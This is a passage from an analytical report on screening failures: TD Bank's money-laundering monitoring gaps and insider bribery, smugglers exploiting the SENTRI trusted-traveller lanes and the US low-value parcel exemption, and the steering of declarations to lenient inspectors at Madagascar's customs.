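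Two other gaps helped the group. It quickly moved about $120 million from the first account to its other accounts at TD, a common sign of laundering, but the bank's scenarios for fast-moving money did not cover internal transfers. TD had also rated the companies high-risk because of their supposed trade in precious metals. A high rating led to periodic reviews but did not change the scenarios applied to a customer, whereas at HSBC a country's rating had decided whether monitoring happened at all. TD reported the group only in April 2022, after law enforcement had contacted the bank.

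Even 161 alerts might not have stopped the laundering, though about 12 a month on a single account should have been hard to overlook. FinCEN found that some transactions by what appears to be the same group did raise alerts. Investigators closed them when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", assuming that firms in the same trade would naturally pay each other. They did this even when there were other warning signs, such as excessive cash. The group thus benefited from both kinds of joint blind spot, because triage missed its largest deposits and reviewers accepted its cover story for some of the rest.

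TD made few changes to its scenarios in these years, and nearly all were meant to reduce the number of alerts. It removed at least nine scenarios and largely gave up below-the-line testing. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. The Department of Justice states that TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN counts a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, but it also describes a freeze that lasted for years.

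### What branch staff saw and reported

David's real name was Da Ying Sze. Between January 2018 and February 2021, his network moved about $474 million through TD. He took in cash from drug sales and other crimes, deposited it in accounts belonging to shell companies and other people, and quickly used the money to send wires or buy official bank cheques, which a bank issues itself. He charged 1 to 2 percent, according to the IRS's *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy* (2022).

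On July 21, 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account's owner sat in the background. He made another for $290,000 at a different branch the same day. TD's transaction data would show a company depositing cash, but only someone in the branch could see that the company's owner was not in charge of the money.

One of the bank's two ways of recording this was the currency transaction report, which is legally required for large cash transactions and must name the person who carried out the transaction. TD's form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees often left them unchanged. As a result, 564 reports covering about $413 million failed to name David as the person making the transaction. Anyone who later searched these reports for one man using many accounts would have had little chance of finding him.

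Employees could also report suspicious activity to the anti-money-laundering department by sending an unusual transaction referral, and several did. One wrote in January 2020 that a group was depositing extremely large amounts of cash and might be laundering money. In late 2020 a branch manager told regional managers that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. But many of David's visits, including the one on July 21, produced no referral. One employee asked a colleague how more than $1 million of cheques bought with cash in a day could not be money laundering, and the colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

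The team that received the referrals was understaffed, processed them by hand and often had a backlog. It knew about David's network, which one member called a "thorn in our side" in July 2020. In August a manager approved a new procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about a customer they had already reported, unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. The procedure contradicted the bank's policy. Several branches received this instruction about David's network, and FinCEN found that staff were sometimes told to stop for as long as six months.

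The team's instruction is understandable, because once an investigation is open, another referral about the same customer may add little evidence about whether the activity is suspicious. But it does show that the customer is still coming in, how much money is involved and who is carrying it. The team gave up most of this information to shorten its queue.

The instruction also led several branch employees to assume that the activity was within the bank's risk tolerance, since the specialists knew about it and had asked them to send no more reports. The specialists had not reached that conclusion. Telling employees that the investigation was still open and that the bank had not approved the activity would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented the misunderstanding.

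David's case therefore involved more than a failure of triage. Some automated alerts on his network, together with the referrals, eventually led TD to file suspicious activity reports. These covered roughly 70 percent of the network's suspicious transactions, but many were filed late. FinCEN found that TD had listed David as a subject in only six of the reports, and that those six captured less than 10 percent of his illicit activity at the bank.

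### Outlier reports and slow account closures

TD also had an internal report that could have exposed the network without a monitoring scenario. It ranked customers and branches by their large cash transactions and purchases of bank cheques. The report for February 2020 showed that two of the network's companies had bought $8.5 million of bank cheques, including $8.3 million bought with cash. These were the highest totals at two branches. Later reports that year singled out more of the network's accounts.

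The reports went to the executive in charge of the bank's compliance with US anti-money-laundering law. She told investigators she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives in her department were also receiving them, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, her one comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly, supposedly to make trends clearer.

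Totals of this kind exposed the catheter suppliers in Operation Gold Rush because officials acted on the surge and suspended payment. TD's ranking was just as good an analysis, but it failed because the bank had not made anyone responsible for responding to it or for checking that someone had. A longer distribution list might not have solved this, since each reader could have assumed that another would respond.

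Between 2018 and 2021, TD took nearly four months on average to close a customer's accounts after deciding to do so. For much of that period, a single employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through the bank while their accounts were awaiting closure. David's network and a second network, which sent money to Colombia, together moved $168 million after TD had decided to close their accounts.

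The detection formula given earlier counts a payment as caught once a reviewer escalates it. TD's delays show that this can overstate how many payments are caught. If the aim is to stop the money, the formula needs a third factor, the share of escalated cases on which the bank acts in time.

### How launderers chose TD

David tried to launder money through numerous financial institutions. He said he sent most of his money to TD because it had by far the most permissive policies and procedures. The amounts are consistent with that, since TD handled about 73 percent of the $653 million he admitted laundering. But he also gave TD employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing his transactions, so he had paid for some of that permissiveness.

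The network that sent money to Colombia compared banks in a similar way. It collected money in accounts at various institutions, wired it to TD and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. About 70 percent of the money it moved to Colombia went through TD accounts. Customers could see all of the reasons that the Department of Justice lists for this. Some branches accepted copies of passports from people who never appeared in person, and TD issued as many as 46 debit cards for one account despite its own limit of 15. TD also charged lower fees for foreign withdrawals than similar banks did.

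Other banks' controls also pushed launderers towards TD. In September 2019 several TD managers discussed the Colombian withdrawals and acknowledged that safeguards at peer banks were shutting these customers out, so they tried TD instead. TD's analysts had already recommended branch training and a review of the rules for opening accounts. The bank made none of these changes over the next 18 months, partly because it worried about the effect on the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Not all of this was criminal, and there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from customers whom other banks had shut out. The jewellery companies may be another example. FinCEN notes that another bank closed their accounts after less than a month, at about the time they started using TD.

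Launderers can learn this way without knowing how the software works. They can open accounts at several banks, see which ones ask questions or close the accounts, and move the money to whichever is easiest. The case records contain no sign that David knew about the retired cash scenario, or that anyone outside TD knew the bank ignored ACH payments. In a 2021 chat, a TD manager did suggest that criminals must see the bank as an "easy target" with old scenarios, but this was a guess.

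He sometimes also used existing accounts with no history of suspicious activity. As with the Medicare suppliers, an account could keep its good record after someone else started using it.

Launderers can choose between banks, which makes it harder to judge a control from one bank's figures. When a peer bank shut out the Colombian network, its laundering problem shrank, but some of the money moved to TD. TD was in the position of the second bank in the earlier hypothetical case, where most criminals leave one bank for another. The peer's control still had some value, since moving is inconvenient and a launderer may run out of banks, but it probably prevented less crime than the peer's data would suggest. A bank that leaves its controls unchanged while others improve can also become more attractive to criminals.

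### Cost-cutting, bribery and honest error

Much of what went wrong at TD came from deliberately cutting costs. The bank followed what it called a "flat cost paradigm", which required departments to keep their budgets level from year to year. It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26 percent. When staff wanted to update the monitoring system's list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. According to FinCEN, an internal review found that adding all the high-risk countries to the monitoring scenarios for cash machines would raise monthly alerts by more than 250 percent. HSBC had also frozen its compliance staffing in 2007 to save money.

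TD could therefore have known what its monitoring missed. Its alert data left out a great deal, but employees found the main gaps anyway and kept proposing ways to close them. Better statistics would have made little difference to managers who already knew about a gap and did not want to pay for the extra alerts.

The penalties were partly meant to change that calculation. TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Department of Justice, and FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty was its largest ever against a bank. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), TD's US banks cannot grow beyond their September 2024 size until they fix the problems. If they miss the deadline, the OCC can make them shrink by up to 7 percent. Two years later the work was still unfinished, and TD was again focusing on its costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

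Bribery explains another part. In July 2026 a judge sentenced a former assistant branch manager to 46 months in prison. The assistant manager had processed about 1,680 bank cheques worth more than $92 million for David's network and accepted over $11,000 in gift cards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*. He never named David on the cash reports, even after a colleague warned him that the activity looked like money laundering. The IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026) reports that his branch handled more of the network's money than any other.

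Five other employees helped launderers move about $39 million to Colombia, often for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. TD's analysts had recommended looking for inside involvement in 2019, but the bank identified none of the five until police arrested one of them in October 2023. Cases are still reaching the courts:

- In June 2026 a judge sentenced a former retail banker to 24 months for taking bribes and helping to launder over $5.5 million, according to the IRS's *TD bank insider sentenced to prison for accepting bribes* (2026).
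- In October a former employee in Florida pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million for small bribes, as Appel reported in *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (2026).

Bribery probably does not explain most of David's case, although it can defeat almost any review if the criminal can choose the reviewer, as importers did in Madagascar's customs service. The assistant manager's cheques made up about a fifth of the money the network moved through TD. Dozens of employees at many branches filed the inaccurate cash reports. Some later said they had believed they did not need to name David when the account holder was also present. David gave gift cards to many people, so it is hard to tell how many of these mistakes were innocent.

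A few failures do look like honest error. The executive was wrong about who received the outlier reports, and branch employees misread the request to stop sending referrals. FinCEN also describes a coding fault that labelled about 7 percent of outgoing international wires as domestic in June 2023, so scenarios missed payments to high-risk countries. TD thought the fault might be ten years old. Any of these errors could happen at a well-funded bank with honest staff, but saving money made them more likely or more harmful. The request to stop came from a team that could not keep up with its queue, and regular tests of the system's coverage might have found the coding fault much sooner.

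The cases are weak evidence of how a well-run screening pipeline would perform against a skilled opponent, because the launderers at HSBC and TD rarely needed much skill, and other banks apparently turned some of the same people away. They are better evidence of how exclusions persist. An excluded category produces no alerts, so it creates no work or backlog, while closing the gap creates both immediately. Even a manager who is neither corrupt nor especially careless may keep putting that off.

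Other financial institutions have also faced large penalties for weak monitoring. Bank of America has since reached a $1.2 billion settlement with the US Treasury over its anti-money-laundering controls. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the case as a warning about poor oversight of monitoring technology. Regulators fined American Express $350 million over findings that include an alleged failure to properly detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*.

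## Fast lanes at the US border: trusted travellers and low-value parcels

HSBC's rating of Mexico and TD's unmonitored payment types were internal settings, and many of the criminals who benefited probably never knew about them. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people and goods entering the country, has made similar judgements in public. It gives approved commuters from Mexico a faster lane, and until 2025 it admitted most parcels worth $800 or less with very little information about them. Smugglers did not need inside knowledge to find out which travellers and parcels qualified.

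### How the SENTRI lane works

The commuter lane is part of SENTRI (Secure Electronic Network for Travelers Rapid Inspection), a programme that began in 1995. According to GAO's *Trusted Travelers* (2014), CBP checks applicants against criminal and terrorist databases and its own records of border violations, takes their fingerprints and interviews them. Applicants who plan to drive across must also register a car, which officers inspect. CBP's policy is to check every member against the databases again each day.

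Joining SENTRI could cut a rush-hour wait at San Ysidro, the busiest land crossing in the US, from more than two hours to less than 15 minutes, according to KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border*, which draws on Associated Press reporting. GAO found that in fiscal year 2013, officers at the busiest crossing with SENTRI lanes spent an average of 25 seconds inspecting a member and 68 seconds inspecting any other driver. SENTRI lanes handled 12.6 million vehicle entries that year, up from 5.9 million in 2009.

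CBP therefore does most of the triage when someone applies, perhaps years before a given crossing. It rates the person as low-risk, and that rating applies to every trip they make.

### El Paso, 2011

On May 26, 2011, Mexican soldiers on a bridge to El Paso pulled over Ana Isela Martinez, a teacher who commuted from Ciudad Juárez with a SENTRI trusted-traveller pass. They found bags containing more than 100 pounds of marijuana in the boot of her car. She said she had never seen the bags, but she spent over a month in jail.

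*At Border, Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler*, an NPR story carried by WVIA, reports the FBI's finding that a gang posted lookouts to watch the SENTRI lane and pick out drivers with regular commutes. The gang used copied keys to load drugs into a driver's car in Mexico at night, then collected them the next morning from wherever the driver had parked in Texas. On an FBI recording, one of the two alleged leaders said he had been tracking the teacher, Martinez, for almost a year and that she was "like a clock".

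SENTRI members have to keep their belongings where officers can see them, so Martinez put her bags on the front seat and never used the boot. CBP presumably wanted to make inspections easier, but the rule also left her with no reason to look in the boot, where the drugs were.

At least five other people were arrested on the US side of the same bridge over 15 months, according to *Law-abiding travelers Duped into Smuggling Drugs Across Border* (Locksmith Ledger, 2011), a reprinted Houston Chronicle story. Two of them pleaded guilty in exchange for less prison time. A jury convicted a third, a college student named Ricardo Magallanes, after an inspector found 112 pounds of marijuana in his car. The courts later threw out all three convictions.

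On its own, each case had looked like a smuggler using an old excuse, and the truth came out partly because two judges happened to compare cases. David Briones, the judge in Magallanes's case, was troubled by the verdict and mentioned it to another judge on the way to the courthouse car park. That judge had just presided over a trial involving the same kind of car, pass and bags, in which the jury had acquitted the driver. Briones then said in court that he thought an injustice had occurred, and federal agents apparently began a new investigation.

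One of the leaders, Jesus Chavez, pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana in a little over a year and received a 20-year sentence, according to ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers*. At about 100 pounds per car, 1,000 kilograms is around 22 loads, and the known arrests, including three in Mexico, seem to involve about seven cars. This suggests that most of the loads got through, but the estimate could be well off because the gang may have had other routes and a conspiracy charge can cover drugs that never moved.

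### San Diego, 2015

In January 2015 a driver who had just used the trusted traveller (SENTRI) lane at San Ysidro noticed strange containers under his car, thought they might be a bomb and called the police. The containers held more than 13 pounds of heroin. KPBS reported at least three similar incidents in San Diego soon afterwards, all involving SENTRI members.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates smuggling, told reporters that it knew of 29 drivers in the area who had unknowingly carried drugs under their cars since July 2011. Six of them had made it past inspectors. These figures don't show what share of such loads inspectors stopped, because nobody reported the loads that got through and that the smugglers recovered. The six are only the cases in which something went wrong for the smugglers after the border.

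CBP had also made members easier to spot by giving them windscreen stickers. It stopped issuing these in 2013, once officers no longer needed them to identify cars, but many drivers left theirs on. A local chamber of commerce urged its own members to remove them.

The practice has continued. In November 2026 a car owner in Tijuana found packages of drugs and a GPS tracker in the car and called the authorities, as Zavala (2026) reported in *Detectan en Tijuana intento de “mula ciega”*. ("Mula ciega", or blind mule, is the usual term for an unwitting carrier.)

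Nobody knows how often drivers carry smuggled loads unwittingly. Caleb Mason, a former federal prosecutor, studied nearly 10,000 arrest reports from California's border crossings between 2006 and 2010. Prosecutors had dropped about 2 percent of the cases, which would be around 200 people, for no obvious reason. Mason told a jury that these drivers were probably unwitting, according to inewsource, a San Diego news organisation. Some of those cases may have collapsed for other reasons. The estimate also leaves out innocent people who pleaded guilty, as two did in El Paso, and unwitting drivers whose loads were never found.

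### What vetting shows about a car

A car can contain drugs because the driver is smuggling them or because someone else put them there. SENTRI's vetting is good evidence about whether the driver is smuggling, since people with clean records and a pass to lose are less likely to do so. It is almost no evidence about whether someone else has planted drugs, because the databases contain nothing about what recently happened to the car and the inspection at enrolment may be years old. Vetting may even make planting more likely, because smugglers look for cars that officers will search less.

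The driver's honesty then helps to hide the drugs. Mason says that apparent nervousness is one of the most common reasons officers send a driver for closer inspection, and a driver who doesn't know about the drugs has no reason to be nervous. At Otay Mesa, another San Diego crossing, officers caught a SENTRI member with nearly 300 pounds of marijuana after he showed signs of nerves, according to FreightWaves' *SENTRI registrant arrested for smuggling drugs at California border*. Martinez would have given them no such clue. An unwitting driver can thus pass both stages of screening, the first because of a genuinely clean record and the second because of a genuinely calm manner.

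Once officers find the drugs, an unwitting driver's honesty helps very little, because many guilty drivers also say they didn't know the drugs were there. The search correctly showed that the car held drugs, but the authorities then took the drugs as proof that the driver knew about them. They make the reverse error in the trusted-traveller lane, where they treat a trustworthy driver as proof of a clean car.

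Innocent people can suffer severely. In another case described by inewsource, a San Diego schoolteacher spent three weeks in jail and lost his job before prosecutors dropped the charges, about eight months after his arrest. A warehouse worker, Ivan Granillo, spent nine months in jail before a jury acquitted him. By contrast, KPBS reported in 2015 that no unwitting driver who had found drugs under their own car had faced charges. Whether a driver is charged may therefore depend on whether they find the drugs before officers do, yet inewsource (2023) found no signs at San Ysidro advising people to check their cars.

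### Officer time and checks inside the lane

The usual defence of fast lanes is that they save time on low-risk travellers, which officers can spend on people the authorities know less about. *Trusted Traveler Programs*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, describes them as a risk-management tool for this reason. At the busiest SENTRI crossing, one officer could inspect up to 144 members' cars in an hour, compared with 53 non-members' cars. According to CBP, its four trusted traveller programmes saved over 270,000 officer hours in fiscal year 2013, roughly the working time of 130 full-time staff.

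Some of this time is probably saved without weakening security. A member's card brings up their details on the officer's screen automatically, and CBP has already done much of the identity checking. But the argument depends on how much more contraband officers found in the other lanes, and the hours saved do not measure that.

Known cases are also rare, which favours keeping the lane. Even if there were a hundred undetected loads for each of ICE's 29 cases, nearly all the cars in San Diego's SENTRI lanes would still have been clean. Abolishing the lane would mean longer questioning at millions of crossings a year, and the questions would do little to uncover a load the driver doesn't know about.

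GAO also reports that trusted travellers commit fewer violations. Officers send some travellers to secondary inspection, a more thorough check. About 1 in 140 of the regular travellers they sent had committed a violation, compared with fewer than 1 in 3,000 of the trusted travellers. GAO calls the difference notable but warns that the rates are not directly comparable, because officers choose whom to inspect differently in the two groups.

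Suppose two lanes each carry a million cars, 100 of which contain drugs. Officers search cars that look suspicious in the regular lane and choose cars at random in the fast lane. Assume that a search always finds any drugs in the car.

| | Regular lane | Fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cars with drugs | 100 | 100 |
| Cars searched | 7,000, on suspicion | 10,000, at random |
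| Searches that find drugs | 50 | 1 |
| Rate among searched cars | 1 in 140 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cars with drugs that get through | 50 | 99 |

In this example, the fast lane looks about 70 times safer, although the two lanes are equally risky and almost twice as many loads get through the fast one. In practice, officers use both methods in both lanes. SENTRI members are probably much less likely than other travellers to smuggle knowingly, but the gap in GAO's figures does not measure how much less likely they are. The violations also include undeclared shopping and arrests on old warrants, so the figures provide little evidence about drugs in particular.

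Seizures prove that smugglers use a lane. In July 2026 officers at San Ysidro found 131 pounds of cocaine in a SENTRI member's vehicle, according to Anguiano Monárrez's *Decomisan 131 libras de cocaína ocultas en camioneta de viajero SENTRI* (2026). San Diego Red's *CBP detiene a usuaria de Sentri con más de 84 libras* (2026) reports another seizure, of almost 87 pounds, in December. CBP alleges that the driver in July was smuggling, but finding drugs in a car does not by itself establish who put them there. Two seizures also cannot show whether smuggling in the lane is rising unless the number of searches is known.

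These finds show that members still face checks. Officers can send any of them to secondary inspection, on suspicion or at random, and may use X-rays and dogs there. These examine the car itself, so the driver's record and manner do not affect the result. CBP changes the criteria for random selection with little or no notice to the officers in the booths. The soldiers who stopped Martinez were doing random checks on the Mexican side of the bridge, and her SENTRI pass did not exempt her.

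Until 2013, two random systems could select members for inspection. One covered only trusted travellers, and the other, COMPEX, also covered regular travellers. As a result, officers referred members at random more often than other drivers. CBP responded by removing COMPEX from the trusted lanes, two years after the El Paso arrests and while ICE was already counting cases in San Diego.

COMPEX was the only selection method that both kinds of lane shared, so its results could have offered a fairer comparison than GAO's overall rates. Members understandably disliked paying for a fast lane and then getting extra searches, but the searches seem to have inconvenienced them fairly little. Officers at San Ysidro and Otay Mesa told GAO that most members they sent to secondary inspection still got through the port faster than regular travellers who were not sent there. CBP could probably have kept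 more of these random checks and most of the lane's benefits.

### The exemption for low-value parcels

For goods, the closest equivalent to SENTRI was the de minimis exemption, which let one person import up to $800 worth of articles a day free of duty. Congress raised the limit from its original $1 to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. The exemption was originally meant to avoid "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents", in the words of a 1953 congressional hearing.

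That is a good reason to waive a small duty, but it has no bearing on whether the contents are dangerous. Fentanyl is up to 50 times stronger than heroin, so even a small package can do great harm. SENTRI members had to pass a background check, whereas a parcel's sender could claim the exemption largely by declaring a low value.

The number of parcels rose from 139 million in 2015 to over 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026). CBP attributes the growth to online shopping, the higher limit and an electronic entry process introduced in 2019. The exemption was intended to save staff time, but spending even one second on each parcel in 2024 would have taken about 378,000 officer hours, more than all four trusted traveller programmes saved in 2013.

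Officers also had little information about the parcels. Under the older process, they used shipping documents to decide whether to release a parcel, but these often did not adequately identify its sender, final recipient or contents. The electronic process required more data, but until 2024 filers could submit it up to 15 days after the goods arrived, often too late to help officers decide which parcels to stop.

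CBP found that goods entering through the electronic process were often undervalued or misclassified. It also reports attempts to use the exemption to smuggle in guns, counterfeit goods, fentanyl and other drugs, and says that the volume of parcels made it harder to stop the chemicals and equipment used to make fentanyl. It says smugglers apparently believe that officers are less likely to catch small parcels. This shows that people abused the exemption, but not how often, because CBP can only describe the shipments it examined.

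According to TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump's Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption* (2026), the law forbids splitting a single order into separate shipments to qualify for the exemption, a tactic similar to launderers' splitting of large cash deposits. But to enforce this rule, an officer has to recognise that several parcels belong to the same order, which is hard when the documents do not reliably name the buyer. That also makes it hard to count how often people broke the rule.

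### Withdrawal of the exemption

President Trump ended the exemption for low-value parcels from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and from all countries on August 29, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had relied on did not authorise tariffs. Trump issued a new order the same day to keep the suspension in place, and in June CBP added its own rules, including a separate one for parcels sent by post.

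A distributor of car parts challenged the suspension and lost in August 2026. In *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com.* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade reasoned that the emergency law lets a president cancel a "privilege", and that the exemption is one. Even if a higher court disagreed, the exemption could not return until CBP's own rules were also removed. Congress has also repealed the exemption, effective July 1, 2027.

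There is much less evidence about the effects. In its June rule, CBP wrote that there had been "no reduction in the overwhelming volume of low-value shipments". If that is right, the withdrawal has changed the duty and paperwork on these parcels far more than their number. CBP's statement does not show whether fewer of them contain drugs.

The withdrawal imposed duty and required fuller information before release. Charging duty raises revenue but seems a weak deterrent to someone shipping fentanyl, since the duty on a supposedly cheap item is tiny compared with the value of the drug. The information requirement seems more useful. CBP considered introducing it alone but rejected the idea, partly because collecting more information without charging duty would raise costs and bring in no revenue. It also pointed out that the electronic process had already supplied extra data and that illegal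 goods had remained difficult to find.

Even if a parcel comes with more information, the sender still chooses what to declare. A false description can be complete and consistent, as the catheter claims were, so an officer may have no reason to open the box.

CBP also expects the added expense to push some illegal goods out of ordinary commerce and into other routes, where it says other safeguards are effective. Some of those goods might go by car. Fewer drug seizures from parcels could therefore mean that smuggling had fallen, that it had moved or that officers were missing more of it. More seizures could mean only that the new data helped officers choose which parcels to open. To tell these explanations apart, CBP would need to search random samples of parcels from before and after the change, and it is too late to collect the earlier sample.

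## Madagascar customs: control over which inspector sees the case

Smugglers at the US border looked for travellers and parcels that officers would barely check. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, some importers' agents instead apparently arranged which inspector would carry out the required checks on their goods. The risk software had given many of these imports high scores, so the weakness in the combined screening was the human review.

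*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines import declarations at the port of Toamasina from January 2015 to November 2018, using records that customs managers provided. Customs collected 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, mostly at Toamasina. The port had about 16 inspectors at a time, each earning around $11,000 a year and overseeing about $17 million in taxes.

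Importers deal with customs through brokers, licensed agents who file the declarations. In a typical half-year, about 46 brokers of any size were active, and each filed 173 declarations on average. Many had worked for customs or hired people who had, and because the town is small, brokers and officials often socialised. Through these ties, brokers could find out which inspectors were lenient, so they had little need to probe the risk model to learn what it flagged.

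### How a declaration reaches an inspector

When a broker registers a declaration, GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps customs with risk analysis, scores its risk from 1 to 9. The declaration also receives a recommended channel: blue for no inspection, yellow for a document check by an inspector, or red for an examination of the cargo. Inspectors can change the channel if they disagree. For a small number of high-risk declarations, GasyNet also sends valuation advice, a detailed report on what the goods are probably worth. The study leaves out goods that needed no check, so every declaration in its main sample went to an inspector.

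Under the official rule, customs software assigns each new declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors therefore receive more declarations, but the broker's identity should not matter. Once differences in speed are allowed for, the assignment should be random, so each inspector should handle about the same share of every broker's declarations. The port manager can reassign a declaration, for example when an inspector is absent, and did so in about 6 percent of cases.

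The inspector then decides whether to correct the declared value, quantity, type or origin of the goods, records any fraud, and sets the tax. The goods leave the port once the importer or broker has paid.

Random assignment matters because inspectors differ. Suppose that 14 of 16 inspectors catch 80 percent of the undervalued declarations they see, and the other two take bribes and catch none. A broker who cannot choose the inspector has, on average, a 70 percent chance of being caught on each false declaration, while one who can choose will pick a bribed inspector and face no risk. The detection formula given earlier uses the reviewers' average rate, so it is misleading if criminals can pick their reviewer.

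### Measuring excess pairing

Chalendard and colleagues looked for brokers and inspectors who met too often, then checked whether the declarations they shared were riskier than others and whether the inspectors treated them more leniently. They measured each pair over half a year:

excess share = (inspector's share of this broker's declarations) − (inspector's share of all declarations)

If an inspector handles 6 percent of the port's declarations and a broker files 200 in half a year, she should receive about 12 of them. Chance would give her more than 20 only about once in a hundred half-years. If she receives 40, her share of this broker's declarations is 20 percent and the excess share is 14 percentage points. The authors simulated the assignments thousands of times, allowing for uncertainty about each inspector's speed, and counted an inspector-broker pair as suspicious only if chance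 was a very unlikely explanation.

Before the customs service changed the system in November 2017, suspicious pairs handled 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or about 10 percent. On average, only 23 of the 690 possible pairs were suspicious in each half-year. But 10 of the 16 inspectors belonged to at least one suspicious pair.

The 10 percent figure probably overstates how many declarations someone steered, because the method flags every declaration that a suspicious pair shares. In the example, someone might have steered 30 declarations to the inspector, while the software assigned the other 170 at random and gave her about 10 of those. The method would flag all 40, including the 10 assigned at random. Among the flagged declarations, the average excess share was 11 percentage points, which suggests that perhaps a third reached their inspector by chance.

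Most of the manipulation seems to have happened inside the IT department, since the software's initial assignments were already skewed. An outside auditor noticed that staff used the system's administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day. Such accounts are normally used only a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally deal with the public. The port manager's reassignments added to the skew. When the researchers showed him their early results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

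Honest inspectors could see some of this. One complained, "I never get the good declarations", and another had worked at the port for seven months without handling a single declaration from certain brokers.

### Riskier goods and lenient treatment

The declarations that suspicious pairs shared were the ones where a broker had most to gain from a friendly inspector:

| | Suspicious pairs | Other declarations |
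|---|---|---|
| Average risk score (1–9) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average tax rate | 36% | 30% |
| GasyNet sent valuation advice | 21% | 8% |
| Estimated tax due above $20,000 | 50% | 26% |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 13% | 8% |

The declared prices also tended to be lower than those for the same kind of goods from the same country. Importers who used several brokers gave their riskier declarations to the brokers with the most excess pairing, though good terms alone may have attracted them. Launderers chose TD Bank in a similar way, by comparing the service on offer.

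The last row of the table shows that inspectors in suspicious pairs recorded fraud more often, although the theory predicts less. Their declarations were also much riskier, so honest inspectors should have found more fraud in them. The result reversed in a comparison of declarations with similar risk scores, tax rates and goods, which also allowed for general differences between inspectors and between brokers. An excess share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 2.8-point fall in the chance of a fraud finding, against an average of 8 percent. Clearance was also about 20 percent faster, saving roughly four hours.

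The result for speed is more robust than the result for fraud. It holds in every reported version of the analysis for this period, whereas the result for fraud is statistically significant only when the analysis allows for differences between brokers. A manager looking only at raw fraud rates would have thought these inspectors unusually vigilant.

### The revenue lost

The average declaration from a suspicious pair brought in $11,423 in tax. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme it would have brought in $2,962 (26 percent) more, and that the port's total revenue would have been 3 percent higher. *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (2020), an earlier draft, gave these figures as 27 and 4 percent. The version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), keeps the estimate of about 3 percent for total revenue.

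These are the highest of five estimates. The authors prefer them because they use prices reported by the exporting countries and weights measured at the port, neither of which importers in Madagascar could easily falsify. The other four estimates put the loss at 8 to 20 percent of the tax on these declarations and 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the port's revenue, depending on the prices used to value the goods.

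The preferred estimate of 26 percent makes more sense as the effect of brokers declaring more honest values, knowing they could not choose the inspector. Sending the same papers to a different inspector would probably not have recovered that much, because inspectors at the port raised the tax on a declaration by only about 2 percent on average.

In a given half-year, the two inspectors with the largest losses accounted for 55 percent of total losses, though they were not necessarily the same two people each time. Five brokers accounted for more than 70 percent of losses. Longer-serving inspectors were more involved than newcomers. In a survey of only 20 of the inspectors, those with more suspicious declarations were also more likely to say that they knew which firms cheated.

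### Why corrupt inspectors looked productive

In a typical half-year, the inspector responsible for the largest losses still collected about $6.5 million in tax, compared with an average of $4.8 million. Chalendard and colleagues explain that inspectors in the scheme collected less than others on valuable declarations, but received so many more of them that their average was higher.

In a hypothetical example, two inspectors, one of them corrupt, each handle 100 declarations. Valuable declarations should yield $30,000 in tax and ordinary ones $5,000, but the corrupt inspector lets brokers pay only $22,000 on the valuable ones.

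| | Honest inspector | Corrupt inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable declarations | 25 | 50 |
| Tax collected on each | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Ordinary declarations | 75 | 50 |
| Tax collected on each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Average tax per declaration | $11,250 | $13,500 |
| Tax lost | $0 | $400,000 |

The corrupt inspector appears 20 percent more productive while costing the state $400,000. Managers used such figures to judge inspectors. According to the World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar*, customs gave the port's inspectors performance contracts in 2016, with seven indicators covering speed, fraud and revenue. The best performer could earn a $1,000 bonus each quarter, and poor performers risked transfer to a less attractive post. Inspectors in the corruption scheme could do well on revenue, and they cleared their partners' declarations unusually fast for the risk involved. Customs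 later adjusted several indicators because inspectors were gaming them.

A fairer measure would compare the tax collected with an independent estimate of the tax due. Managers could also compare inspectors only on cases that the software had assigned at random, since each inspector would then have a similar mix of cases. Steering gave brokers a lenient inspector and also spoiled the comparison that might have exposed the leniency.

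### Randomisation by an outside body

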